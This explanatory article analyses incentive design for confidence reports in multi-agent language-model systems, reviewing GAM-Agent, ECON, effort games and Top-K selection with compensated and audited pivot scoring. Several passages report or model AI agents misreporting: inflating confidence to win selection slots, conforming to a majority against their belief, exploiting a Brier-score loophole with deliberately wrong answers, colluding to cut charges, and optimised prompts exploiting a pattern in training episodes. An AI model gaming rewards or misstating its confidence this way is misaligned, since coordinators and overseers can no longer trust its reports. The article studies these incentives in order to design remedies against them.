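The improvement can be short-lived. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), average accuracy on four reasoning tests peaked after about 10 training steps and then declined while the model's entropy kept falling. After the peak, a measure like GAM-Agent's would have given the model more weight as its accuracy fell.

None of these experiments trained a model to win influence over other agents, so they show how training can change the measure, but not what developers would do with it. In the most extreme case, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for low entropy, and the model ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Such a model puts nearly all its probability on one token at every step, so GAM-Agent's formula would assign it an uncertainty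 close to 0 and the largest weight in almost any group.

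## Choosing the answer together with the confidence

The results so far hold each agent's answer fixed and let the agent choose only its reported confidence. A real agent also chooses its answer. GAM-Agent's payoff rewards agents for agreeing with one another, so an agent can raise its payoff by changing its answer, its confidence or both.

### What existence proofs can still establish

A strategy now consists of a reply R and an uncertainty U. The set of replies is not convex, so the fixed-point proof that a pure equilibrium exists no longer applies.

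A mixed equilibrium exists whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, and this game meets both conditions if replies have a maximum length. There are finitely many replies of at most 1,000 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the set stays compact when each reply is paired with an uncertainty from 0 to 1. Language models already sample their text at random, so a mixed strategy is less artificial than it may sound, but their sampling probabilities need not be the equilibrium ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open what such an equilibrium means in practice.

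For λ up to 1, claiming certainty (U = 0) is an agent's best report whatever the answers are, so solving the game only requires comparing answers at U = 0. The calculations below rely on this and, like the earlier ones, do not appear in the GAM-Agent paper.

### The price of dissent

Suppose three agents all claim certainty, so each has a weight of 1/3, and λ = 0.5. Two of them answer A. The third privately favours B, which has nothing in common with A. If it answers B, its payoff is just its own weight, 0.333. If it answers A, it also gets 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/3) for agreeing with the others, for a total of 0.667. Neither payoff depends on which answer is right, so the agent does better by joining the majority even if it is 99% sure of B.

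Now add a reward ρ that an agent receives when its own answer proves correct. If the third agent gives B a 0.7 chance of being right and A a 0.3 chance, it expects

dissent: 1/3 + 0.7ρ

joining the majority: 1/3 + (2/3)λ + 0.3ρ

Joining the majority is the better choice when (2/3)λ > 0.4ρ, or λ > 0.6ρ. At λ = 0.5, the reward for being right, ρ, has to exceed 0.833 for the agent to give the answer it believes. Larger groups strengthen the incentive to join, because the majority holds more of the weight. With nine agents against one, the threshold drops to λ = 0.44ρ.

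The threshold also depends on how the system measures similarity. Zhang and colleagues suggest several methods, including comparing text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two replies that describe the same picture and differ only in their conclusion might score 0.8. The penalty for dissent then falls to a fifth, and conforming is the better strategy only when λ > 3ρ. An agent could exploit this by copying most of the majority's reply and changing the conclusion.

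There is a reasonable case for rewarding agreement. If three agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-way question, and their errors are independent, an outvoted agent should lower its belief in its own answer to 0.4 and switch for the sake of accuracy alone. In the example, the agent's belief is still 0.7 after it has taken the other answers into account, perhaps because it has read a document that the other agents have not. The agreement term does harm in such cases, where the group most needs the dissenter's information.

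A proper score for confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the agent also chooses the answer on which it is scored. Under the Brier score, an agent that honestly reports its probability q of being correct has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q). That is 0.79 whether it answers B with a confidence of 0.7 or A with a confidence of 0.3. It could get a perfect score of 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

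Rewarding correctness as well removes this loophole. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of y − (r − y)² gives an honest agent q² on average, or 0.49 for B and 0.09 for A. The difference is 0.40, the same as with the reward for correctness alone. If the agent receives ρ times this reward plus the agreement term, and the weights stay equal whatever it reports, it still joins the majority when λ > 0.6ρ. But it now reports 0.3 when it does, so the coordinator can see that one of the three matching answers was given with low confidence.

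### Agreement on a wrong answer

Conformity also produces several equilibria. Suppose all three agents give B a 0.7 chance of being right, A a 0.3 chance and a third answer, C, no chance. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 and replies that have nothing in common, the payoffs are as follows.

| Answer all three give | Each agent's expected payoff | Best it can get by switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.947 | 0.453 |
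| A | 0.787 | 0.613 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.613 |

All three rows are Nash equilibria. The agents can be stuck on A, although each assigns B a higher probability, and even on C, which they all rule out. They would all gain by switching to B together, but an agent that switches alone loses more in agreement than it gains in expected correctness. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent answers A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.26. Its expected payoff is 0.70, less than that of agreeing on either A or B.

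Pure equilibria exist here even when the agents disagree about the truth. The proof adds λ/N times the summed similarity of all pairs of replies to ρ times the sum of each agent's belief in its own answer. If similarity is symmetric, a change in one agent's answer changes this total by exactly as much as it changes that agent's payoff, which makes this a potential game. With finitely many replies, some combination gives the highest total, and at that combination no agent can gain by switching alone. This argument does not require convexity, so agents need not randomise even though the fixed-point proof fails.

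If two agents favour A and one favours B, each with a belief of 0.7, an honest split is an equilibrium as long as λ is at most 0.6ρ. Above that, the split is no longer an equilibrium, but agreement on A and agreement on B both are.

The reward ρ requires someone to know the right answer eventually. Bayesian Truth Serum is a rule for cases where nobody does. Each voter also predicts how the others will answer, and the rule rewards strategic human voters for truthful answers at equilibrium. Liu tried it on 871 code-review items judged by four language models in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* Every variant was about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Liu points out that the models are not strategic agents and largely share their training data. The experiment compared ways of combining votes, so it does not show how models would vote if the rule determined their rewards.

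### Games in which agents choose answers or effort

Four other games for language models let the agents choose something besides a confidence figure. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ECON. *From Self-Check to Consensus* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2025) treats the choice among candidate answers as a game between a generator and a verifier. The other two games are about effort. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents MAC-SPGG, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game in which checking takes effort.

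| Game | Players | Action | Payoff | Equilibrium | Is confidence a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON | Answering models and a coordinator | Two sampling settings | Similarity to the final answer, task score, contribution to the group | Bayesian Nash | No |
| Decoding game | Generator and verifier | Probabilities for candidate answers, which also rank them | Agreement between the two | Perfect Bayesian, more than one | Partly: they choose probabilities but report to no coordinator |
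| MAC-SPGG | Models that write in turn | Quality of a contribution | Share of the group's result plus a bonus, minus costs and penalties | Subgame perfect, unique | No |
| Moral-hazard game | Agents that can each check another's case | Costly query or cheap local answer | Local reward and a share of team success, minus the query cost | Nash, one or two pure equilibria | No |

None of them lets an agent gain influence by overstating its confidence, so their equilibrium results cannot show that confidence reports will be honest.

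### Rewards for agreement

ECON's coordinator sends a short strategy to three models. They answer without seeing one another's work, and the coordinator combines their answers. A small network attached to each model sets its repetition penalty and its temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. In this game, a "belief" is a learned guess about the other agents' behaviour and is unrelated to q.

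Temperature could affect a confidence report, though it isn't one itself. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the token's contribution to GAM-Agent's uncertainty measure drops from 0.65 to 0.26. If a coordinator computed uncertainty from the adjusted probabilities, an agent that controlled its temperature could appear more confident without having any more information.

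The action is two bounded numbers rather than a text, so the strategy set is compact and convex. Xie and colleagues also need the payoff to be quasi-concave in the action, and say their reward design guarantees this. But the proof in the appendix assumes quasi-concavity instead of deriving it from the reward. This gap matters less for mixed strategies, where the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities.

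They also bound the regret, the total shortfall from equilibrium play, by a constant multiple of √T after T steps. With four times as many steps, the bound on total regret doubles, so the bound on the average shortfall per step halves. This result assumes that the learning errors shrink at certain rates.

The reward is a weighted sum of similarity to the coordinator's final answer, the task score and a measure of contribution, with weights that sum to 1. If agents could choose their answers directly, this reward would create the same pressure to conform. Suppose the final answer is A, the similarity between A and B is zero, and the contribution measure is the same for both. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.7 to B being correct and 0.3 to A would answer A whenever the weight on similarity exceeded 0.4 times the weight on the task score.

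The agreement reward seems to have helped. On MATH, a set of competition problems, LLaMA 3.1 70B scored 81.47% with the full reward, 74.32% with the similarity reward alone and 62.71% with a random one. Three rounds of debate scored 71.58%. Agreement with the final answer is probably a useful training signal when that answer is usually right.

ECON used 21.4% fewer tokens on average than three-round debate. The abstract reports an 11.2% gain over other multi-model methods, but in the results section that is the gain over Tree of Thoughts, a search method, and the gain over rStar, the multi-model system, is 6.4%. Whether equilibrium explains the gains is less clear. Training stops when the output and loss are stable and the average reward is high enough, which does not test whether an agent could gain by changing its own strategy. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of mixed groups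 to the difficulty of reaching equilibrium, yet a mix of small models beat three copies of LLaMA 3.1 8B on MATH, 74.24% to 67.70%.

The decoding game extends *The Consensus Game*, an earlier signalling game between a generator and a discriminator. The generator is told at random to give a correct or an incorrect answer, then picks a candidate. The verifier sees the candidate and judges whether it is correct. Both players score 1 if the verdict matches the instruction and 0 otherwise.

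With two candidates, both players get the full payoff if the generator uses the true answer to signal "correct" and the false one to signal "incorrect", and the other player reads them that way. They also get it if they both use the opposite code. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, then has the players rank n candidates and gives them a payoff of 1 only if their rankings match. Any shared ranking is an equilibrium, so a four-option question has 4! = 24 equilibria (n! in general), most of which put a wrong answer first.

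To choose among them, the method starts both players from the language model's own probabilities and updates each towards the other's last move. It also subtracts the largest gap between their probabilities from the payoff. This penalty makes the players' confidence part of the game, but it depends only on how closely they agree. If both put 0.9 on the same wrong answer and agree on the rest, the penalty is zero, so the accuracy has to come from the model's initial probabilities.

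That judgement was often good enough. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, LLaMA-13B improved from 71.2% to 78.1%, ahead of the 76.6% reported for the much larger PaLM-540B and the 76.4% reached by the earlier consensus method. On RACE-High, a reading test, the earlier method scored higher than the new one, 62.8% to 60.3%. The published version adds a result for DeepSeek-7B, which improved by 12.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

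### Rewards for effort

An agent's chance of being right also depends on how much work it does, which uses tokens and time. If agents share the reward for a good result but each must use its own tokens and time, they may leave the work to others. Suppose there are three agents, and a unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff of the agent that makes it and adds 0.5 to the payoff of all three. If everyone contributes a unit, each gains 0.5 overall. But whatever the others do, an agent loses 0.5 by contributing its own unit, so in equilibrium nobody contributes.

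MAC-SPGG changes the payoffs to prevent this. The agents write in turn, each building on the earlier text, and the last agent's score counts as the group's score. Each agent receives a share of the group's score, plus a bonus that grows with both its own score and the group's. Its payoff is reduced by an amount that depends on the quality of its own contribution, and by a penalty if the group's score misses a target. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the share, bonus and penalty are large enough, the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best from its turn onwards whatever the earlier agents did. In that equilibrium, every agent contributes and the group meets its target.

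The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that every contribution has a quality above zero, on the grounds that a language model always produces something, so the finding that everyone contributes is unsurprising. Another is that an agent's share of one more unit of group score exceeds the highest marginal cost of quality, so an agent whose effort raised the group's score one for one would contribute even without the bonus. The theorem is more informative about earlier agents, whose work affects the final score only through later ones.

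In the experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model and two 8-billion-parameter models together scored 78% on MMLU and 93% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when each saw only the previous reply. The game's reward helped them cooperate, and without it they scored 72% and 79%. The order of the models mattered even more, and the reward could not make up for a weak final writer. With the smallest model last, the scores dropped as low as 48% and 66%.

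Malenfant's game makes effort a choice between two actions. Each agent has a case with one hidden unsafe option, which only another agent can reveal. That agent can pay for a query and post a warning, or answer an easy local question for a sure reward of 0.35. A correct final choice on its own case is worth 0.15, and success by the whole team is worth 0.50 to each agent if they share it equally. With two agents, a query cost of 0.10 and correct use of every warning, the payoffs are:

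| | Agent 2 queries | Agent 2 answers locally |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1 answers locally** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to query, and also for both to answer locally. The querying equilibrium has a higher payoff but is fragile, because an agent should query only if it thinks the other is at least 90% likely to query too. If a query costs more than 0.15, only the local equilibrium remains, although both agents would be better off querying as long as the cost is below 0.30.

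In a separate test, Malenfant scripted the partner to cooperate and varied the agent's share of the team reward. A self-interested agent should query when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched actions close to this threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where querying lowered its payoff, and Opus in 46.3%, although both had correctly identified which action had the higher payoff. In their written explanations, they sometimes prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

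Rewarding the team's result does not guarantee that anyone does the checking. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts in response to scores, to improve Muse Spark 1.1's play. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the training episodes, where the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

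## Selecting agents by confidence, and payments for honest reports

Coordinators can often use only a few answers. A coordinator might pass two agents' documents to the next model, or send two diagnoses to an engineer, and drop the rest. Under Top-K selection, it ranks the agents by reported confidence and takes the K highest. A slight exaggeration can lift an agent from just below the cutoff into a full slot, which is as much as a large exaggeration would gain it. With GAM-Agent's weights, a slight exaggeration brings only slightly more influence.

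*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) described the problem. In its simplest case, a coordinator asks each agent for its probability of completing a task, gives the task to the agent that reports the highest probability, and pays that agent a fixed sum only if it succeeds. An agent that fails loses nothing, so every agent does best by claiming a probability of 1.

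### Why a proper score fails near the cutoff

Suppose a slot is worth b to the agent that gets it, and the coordinator also pays every agent the Brier score multiplied by a weight η. An agent with belief q that reports q + d loses ηd² in expected score. If the exaggeration lifts it over the cutoff, it gains b. As Zhou and colleagues prove, exaggerating therefore pays whenever

b > ηd²

With η = 1, an agent that believes 0.65 but needs to report 0.70 loses 0.0025 by exaggerating. Any benefit above 0.0025 is enough to make it do so.

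A larger η narrows the range of agents that gain by exaggerating but doesn't eliminate it. Any agent within √(b/η) of the cutoff still gains. If b = 1, that is the whole range of probabilities at η = 1, a band of 0.1 at η = 100 and a band of 0.01 at η = 10,000. Some agents always gain because they get the full benefit as soon as their report reaches the cutoff, while the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration.

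Agents also react to each other's exaggeration. The examples from here on apply the published formulas to small cases and do not come from the papers. Suppose K = 1, b = 0.04 and η = 1, so an agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to win. If two agents believe 0.9 and 0.5, honesty is an equilibrium, because the weaker agent can't profitably close a gap of 0.4. If they believe 0.7 and 0.6, there is no pure equilibrium. When both are honest, the weaker agent gains by reporting just over 0.7. The stronger agent then reports slightly more, and the two keep raising their reports until they pass 0.8, when the weaker agent gives up and returns to 0.6. The stronger agent can then drop back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats. With b = 1, the reports stop rising only when both agents claim certainty, and a coin toss decides the winner.

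A benefit that rises smoothly with the report has a much milder effect. If the agent gets b·r instead of a slot, its expected payoff is

br + η[1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²]

The slope is b − 2η(r − q), which is zero at

r = q + b/(2η)

or the agent reports 1 if this figure is higher than 1. With b = 0.1 and η = 1, every agent adds 0.05 to its belief. The ranking stays the same, doubling η halves the inflation, and a coordinator that knows b can subtract the 0.05 again, except from agents at the ceiling. With a hard cutoff and the same values, an agent up to 0.32 below the cutoff adds whatever it needs to cross and an agent further away adds nothing, so no single correction works.

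A coordinator can smooth the cutoff by choosing at random, giving higher reports a better chance. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) suggests the softmax rule, under which an agent's odds grow exponentially with its report, as GAM-Agent's weights do. Suppose two agents believe 0.7 and 0.6, b = 0.1, η = 1, and the probability of choosing an agent is proportional to exp(10r), where r is its report. In equilibrium, each agent adds 0.098 to its belief, so the reports still rank the agents correctly, but the coordinator picks the stronger one only 73% of the time. It is right 67.3% of the time, compared with 70% if it could see the beliefs and always pick the stronger agent.

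### What models did without help

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models exaggerate their confidence to be selected. They used 200 web-search queries from the AgentWebBench benchmark and six agents, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The coordinator selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The researchers again froze each agent's first report and used it as a proxy for the agent's belief. The models then reported a second time under each payoff, without a calculator.

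| Payoff described to the model | Average change from the neutral condition | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| Slot only | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Slot and Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose first reported confidence was below the cutoff. None of them crossed it in the neutral condition, so ordinary variation between two requests does not explain the crossings in the other conditions. The Brier score clearly helped, but half of the agents that could displace a rival still did.

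The payment for honest reports helped more than the theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues set both the slot's value and the score's weight to 1, so crossing raises an agent's payoff whatever the gap, as long as its rivals don't change their reports. A perfect payoff maximiser would therefore have crossed every time. The models may have failed to work this out, or they may have been reluctant to overstate their confidence. This experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

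### Compensated scoring

If adding a benefit to a proper score causes the problem, the coordinator can subtract that benefit from the payment. Boutilier worked out this remedy for human experts. In his example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A proper score alone may not stop the forecaster from predicting rain to get the hall rented. So the mayor pays the score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the resulting decision.

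Applied to Top-K selection, the payment to each agent is

ηS − b if the agent gets a slot, and ηS if it does not

where S is the Brier score. The agent with a slot also receives b from the slot itself, so the two cancel and every agent ends up with ηS. Its best report is then its belief. Boutilier also proves the converse: in his model, a payment makes honesty the only best report exactly when it has this form, a strictly proper score minus the benefit.

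Boutilier first considers a more generous rule, which compensates the expert for any loss from not getting its favourite decision. Here that means paying b to every agent without a slot. All agents then get b whatever they report, so they have no reason to lie, but the score is needed to give them a reason to be honest.

Agents may not want to take part on these terms. With b = 1 and η = 1, an agent that believes 0.7 and gets the slot has an expected payoff of 0.79. If it expected the coordinator to pick it by default, it would do better to stay silent and keep the full 1. Boutilier's condition for strong participation is that honest reporting must be worth at least as much to an agent as its favourite decision, whatever it believes. The expected Brier score is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.75, so the coordinator would have to pay every agent a further 0.25. This includes agents it didn't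 select, so the cost rises with the number of agents. Boutilier likewise finds that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts in a market where they revise one another's forecasts.

The rule also requires the coordinator to know b. This is easy if the coordinator awards the benefit itself, for example as points or a query quota. It is much harder if a company gains future customers or useful data when its model gets the slot. Boutilier shows that a small error in the estimated benefit leaves a small incentive to misreport, but a small incentive can still produce a large misreport. If the coordinator deducts 0.95 and the slot is worth 1, the remaining 0.05 is enough for an agent with η = 1 to exaggerate by up to √0.05, or about 0.22.

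Such a lie can do only limited harm, because the agent can displace only a rival whose report is at most 0.22 above its own belief. Boutilier therefore proposes scores that penalise misreports most heavily near the points where the decision changes. The mayor knows in advance what chance of rain would change the plan, but under Top-K selection the cutoff depends on the rivals' reports, so a designer would have to penalise misreports heavily almost everywhere.

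### The audited pivot mechanism

Zhou and colleagues keep the compensation and the score and add a charge for displacing other agents. Their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism pays each agent

−(selection benefit) − (Clarke charge) + (z ÷ ε) × [x·y + ηS]

The first term is the deduction from compensated scoring. The Clarke charge, named after the economist Edward Clarke, is the loss the agent's presence imposes on the others. The coordinator uses the other agents' reports to calculate what they would contribute if this agent were absent, then subtracts what they contribute with it present. With one slot, the winner pays the highest report among its rivals, and the others pay nothing.

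In the last term, x is the public value of the agent's slot, which is zero if it has none, and y is 1 if its answer is right. So the agent earns its score plus credit for being both selected and right. The factor z ÷ ε accounts for auditing. The coordinator audits each answer with probability ε, and z is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With ε = 0.3, an audited agent gets 3.33 times the amount in brackets and an unaudited agent gets nothing, so the average payment equals the amount in brackets.

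In an example with K = 1, η = 1 and x = 1, three agents have beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The second and third report honestly. The first can report 0.6 and lose to the second, or report 0.75 and win.

| Part of the first agent's expected payoff | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the slot | 0 | b |
| Deduction for that benefit | 0 | −b |
| Brier score | 0.7600 | 0.7375 |
| **Total under compensated scoring** | **0.7600** | **0.7375** |
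| Credit for being selected and right | 0 | 0.6000 |
| Clarke charge | 0 | −0.7000 |
| **Total under the pivot mechanism** | **0.7600** | **0.6375** |

The agent loses 0.0225 by lying under compensated scoring and 0.1225 under the pivot mechanism. The extra 0.10 is the coordinator's loss from getting an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right instead of 0.7. If a lie doesn't change which agent is selected, the liar loses the same amount under both rules. For example, the first agent loses 0.0025 under either rule if it reports 0.65.

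The proof of truthfulness generalises this example. Once the benefit cancels, agent i's expected payoff is

[x_i q_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j r_j] − H_i + η × (expected score)

where H_i is the most that the others could contribute without agent i. Nothing agent i reports can change H_i. The coordinator assigns the slots so as to maximise Σ x_j r_j over all the agents. If agent i reports q_i, this sum is exactly the expression in square brackets, so the coordinator is already maximising that part of agent i's payoff. A different report can leave the bracket unchanged or lower it, but can't raise it. The score is highest only at r = q, so any lie loses at least η(r − q)². The argument holds for any reports by the others, honest or not, which makes truth a dominant strategy.

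Without the score, an honest report would be just one of many equally good reports. The first agent could report any confidence below 0.7, lose the slot and get the same payoff. In one of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, an agent with a belief of 0.165 did equally well with every report from 0.01 to 0.36.

Both remedies make honesty optimal for agents that maximise perfectly, so the extra terms matter only when agents fall slightly short of that. An agent at a distance d below the cutoff that overstates its confidence to cross it loses ηd² under compensated scoring and about d + ηd² under the pivot mechanism with a slot value of 1. At d = 0.05 and η = 1, the losses are 0.0025 and about 0.0525. Compensated scoring would need a weight η of 21 to deter this lie as strongly, and a weight of 101 at d = 0.01.

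The extra term also reduces the damage when the coordinator underestimates a benefit. An unmodelled benefit of 0.05 makes lying profitable for agents up to 0.22 below the cutoff under compensated scoring, but only for those within 0.048 of it under the pivot mechanism. But Zhou and colleagues prove that any leftover benefit, however small, still makes lying profitable for an agent close enough to the cutoff.

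### Risk, cost and collusion

The audits keep the payments right on average but make them vary widely. In the example, the honest second agent expects a total of 0.89. With ε = 0.3, it has a 70% chance of not being audited, in which case it pays its Clarke charge of 0.60 and receives nothing. If it is audited, it gets 5.77 for a right answer and 1.10 for a wrong one.

An agent that dislikes risk might report less than it believes to avoid the charge. Porter and colleagues proposed related payments that depend on whether tasks succeed. In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings found that these payments work if and only if the agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. Zhou and colleagues also assume that their agents are risk-neutral.

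An agent would find it hard to learn from experience that honest reports earn more. The first agent's payment for an honest report has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the coordinator audits every answer and 1.17 if it audits 30%. Under compensated scoring, lying lowers the agent's expected payment by 0.0225, so at the 30% audit rate it would take about 2,700 rounds for the noise in its average payment to shrink to the size of that loss. The Brier score is 1 minus a penalty, and the coordinator could reduce the noise by paying the 1 whether or not it audits the answer and applying the audit factor only to the penalty. This keeps the incentives the same but lowers the standard deviation to 0.41 and the number of rounds to about 330.

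Zhou and colleagues measured the same trade-off by holding the reports fixed and redrawing the audits. When they audited 10% of answers instead of all of them, the variance of the payments rose 15.4-fold on the web-search task and 30.1-fold on diagnosing database faults. In more than half of the cases, the coordinator audited nobody.

The payments can also cost more than the answer is worth. The three honest agents in the example expect Brier scores totalling 2.30, and the winner's credit exceeds its charge by 0.10. The coordinator takes back b, so with b = 1 it pays out 1.40 on average for an answer with an expected value of 0.70. A smaller η reduces the payout but also weakens the penalty for lying. Zhou and colleagues leave the question of a balanced budget open. This question matters when the agents belong to different companies that expect money, and much less when the payoff is a number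 in a prompt or a training signal.

They also leave out collusion, and the Clarke charge is vulnerable to it. The second agent pays 0.60 because the first reports 0.6. If the first reports 0.5 instead, it loses 0.01 in score and saves the second agent 0.10, so together they gain 0.09. This lie doesn't change who gets the slot, but it makes the first agent's report wrong. A company that runs several of the competing agents could easily arrange this. Under compensated scoring it would gain nothing, because each agent's payoff depends only on its own report and its own answer.

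Finally, the guarantee covers only reports about answers that the agents have already written. An agent that chooses its answer can still exploit the Brier score's loophole by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The second agent would get 1.00 this way, compared with 0.89 for its good answer. An audited reward for correctness, given whether or not the agent gets a slot, would close the loophole here too.

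### Models that could see the payoffs

Clarke charges are hard to calculate unaided, so Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that returned the expected payoff of each report they were allowed to make. The tool did not mark the best report, and each model still chose which one to submit.

| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Selection identical to honest selection | Reports with the highest payoff |
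|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Pivot mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Under the plain Brier score, agents crossed the cutoff 75.3% of the time with the tool and 51.6% without it. The two experiments used different prompts, but the difference suggests that the unaided models held back partly because they had not worked out what they could gain by exaggerating. If so, models that are better at working out payoffs may exaggerate more under a flawed rule.

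Compensated scoring and the pivot mechanism both removed nearly all of the distortion, but compensated scoring did better on most measures. Its reports were closer to the agents' beliefs, and the share of queries on which it made the same selection as honest reporting was 7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). This may be because its payoff table has a single peak at the agent's belief, while the pivot mechanism's table also jumps wherever the selection changes.

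The pivot mechanism had fewer crossings and a lower Brier loss (the average squared error of the reports), at 0.403 compared with 0.412. Fully honest reports of the agents' frozen beliefs would have had a loss of 0.414, slightly worse than either, so the lower loss is not a sign of greater honesty. These beliefs were very poor, since an agent that always answered 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25.

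This experiment shows that models will usually pick the best-paying report from a table. It does not show that they would be honest under either remedy without the tool, because Zhou and colleagues tested models without it only in the neutral, slot-only and Brier conditions.

### Reports chosen by an optimiser

In their remaining tests, Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the reports instead of the models. It read each agent's frozen belief, calculated the expected payoff of every permitted report and submitted the one with the highest. The results therefore describe the payment rules and don't show how a model would behave. The results for the 200 web-search queries are below. Search quality is NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the final five.

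| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Selection identical to honest selection | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot only | 0.361 | 2.2% | 0.274 |
| Slot and Brier score | 0.354 | 0% | 0.328 |
| Pivot mechanism without the score | 0.059 | 70.2% | 0.379 |
| Full pivot mechanism | 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.452 |

Selecting by the frozen beliefs gives 0.453, so the full mechanism recovers almost everything lost to lying. The program optimised each agent's report assuming that the others reported honestly. This assumption makes no difference under the pivot mechanism, where honest reporting is best whatever the others report. Under the first two rules, agents would react to one another's inflated reports, so those rows do not describe an equilibrium.

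With the plain Brier score, the program moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.668 on average and the Qwen models' by about 0.2. DeepSeek's beliefs were by far the most accurate, with a Brier loss of 0.138 compared with more than 0.5 for both Qwen models. The difference in movement depends on how far each belief was from the cutoff, not on DeepSeek being more strategic, since the same program wrote all the reports. Still, it shows that good calibration doesn't prevent distorted reports when agents are selected by the confidence they report.

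The database task had 50 faults, each with one or two causes. Six specialist agents ran diagnostic queries, compared findings over two rounds and competed for two slots. Selection met the benchmark's standard for success 62.7% of the time with the plain Brier score and 90.7% with the pivot mechanism. On faults with two causes, the top-ranked agent was right 48% of the time under the Brier score and every time under the pivot mechanism. Without its score term, the pivot mechanism still succeeded 88% of the time, although the reports were off by 0.531 on average. A coordinator can therefore select well without accurate reports, but it needs them to judge how far to trust the agents it selects.

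Most of these gains come from cancelling the selection benefit. When the program maximised its payoff exactly and could submit the true belief, compensated scoring and the pivot mechanism gave the same reports, selections and search quality. To distinguish the two methods, Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the calculated payoffs. With errors of 0.05, a wrong report changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. Search quality was 0.299 under compensated scoring and 0.356 under the pivot mechanism. They also calculated the smallest loss an agent would take in each case by lying to change the selection. This loss averaged 0.335 under compensated scoring and 0.646 under the pivot mechanism.

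Larger payments alone do not explain this advantage. When the researchers raised the weight of the score in compensated scoring to 1.43, which equalised the range of payoffs, the error rate only fell to 17.2%. The advantage disappeared at a weight of about 8, but that weight also multiplies the score's contribution to the payment variance by 64.

When the coordinator's estimate of the benefit was off by 5% in either direction, the pivot mechanism reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases and compensated scoring did so in about 15%, down from 100% for both. Overestimating the benefit is harmful because the coordinator then deducts too much, which gives agents a reason to avoid selection by reporting less confidence than they have. A 5% error is small when estimating something like the value of future traffic, so the theoretical guarantee may be of little practical use for agents with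 outside interests.

More accurate beliefs don't always lead to better selection, even when agents report them honestly. When Zhou and colleagues first let the agents revise their confidence together, the Brier loss of their beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But search quality with honest reports also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364, because the revised figures were worse at distinguishing the best agents from the rest. Strategic reports under the plain Brier score lowered search quality further, to 0.301, and the pivot mechanism restored it to 0.364.

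### When the coordinator can check only the selected answers

Both remedies score agents that did not get a slot, so the coordinator has to check their answers too. This is feasible in the web-search task, since a judge can decide whether a document is relevant without passing it on. With six agents and an audit rate of 0.3, the coordinator needs 1.8 such checks per query on average. But if success means completing a task, such as fixing a fault in a running system, the coordinator may never learn whether an agent it turned down would have succeeded.

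Paying the score only to selected agents distorts the reports even when the slot is worth nothing. In the example with beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the first agent would get no score if it reported honestly and an expected 0.74 if it reported 0.75 and won. Paying only the penalty part of the score creates the opposite incentive. The second agent would expect a penalty of 0.21 if it reported honestly and won, so it would rather report less than 0.6 and not be selected.

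Economists know this problem from decision markets, in which experts forecast what would happen under each of several options and the decision maker then chooses one. Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with the first explicit formal treatment. His own model avoids the problem because the mayor's decision does not affect whether it rains.

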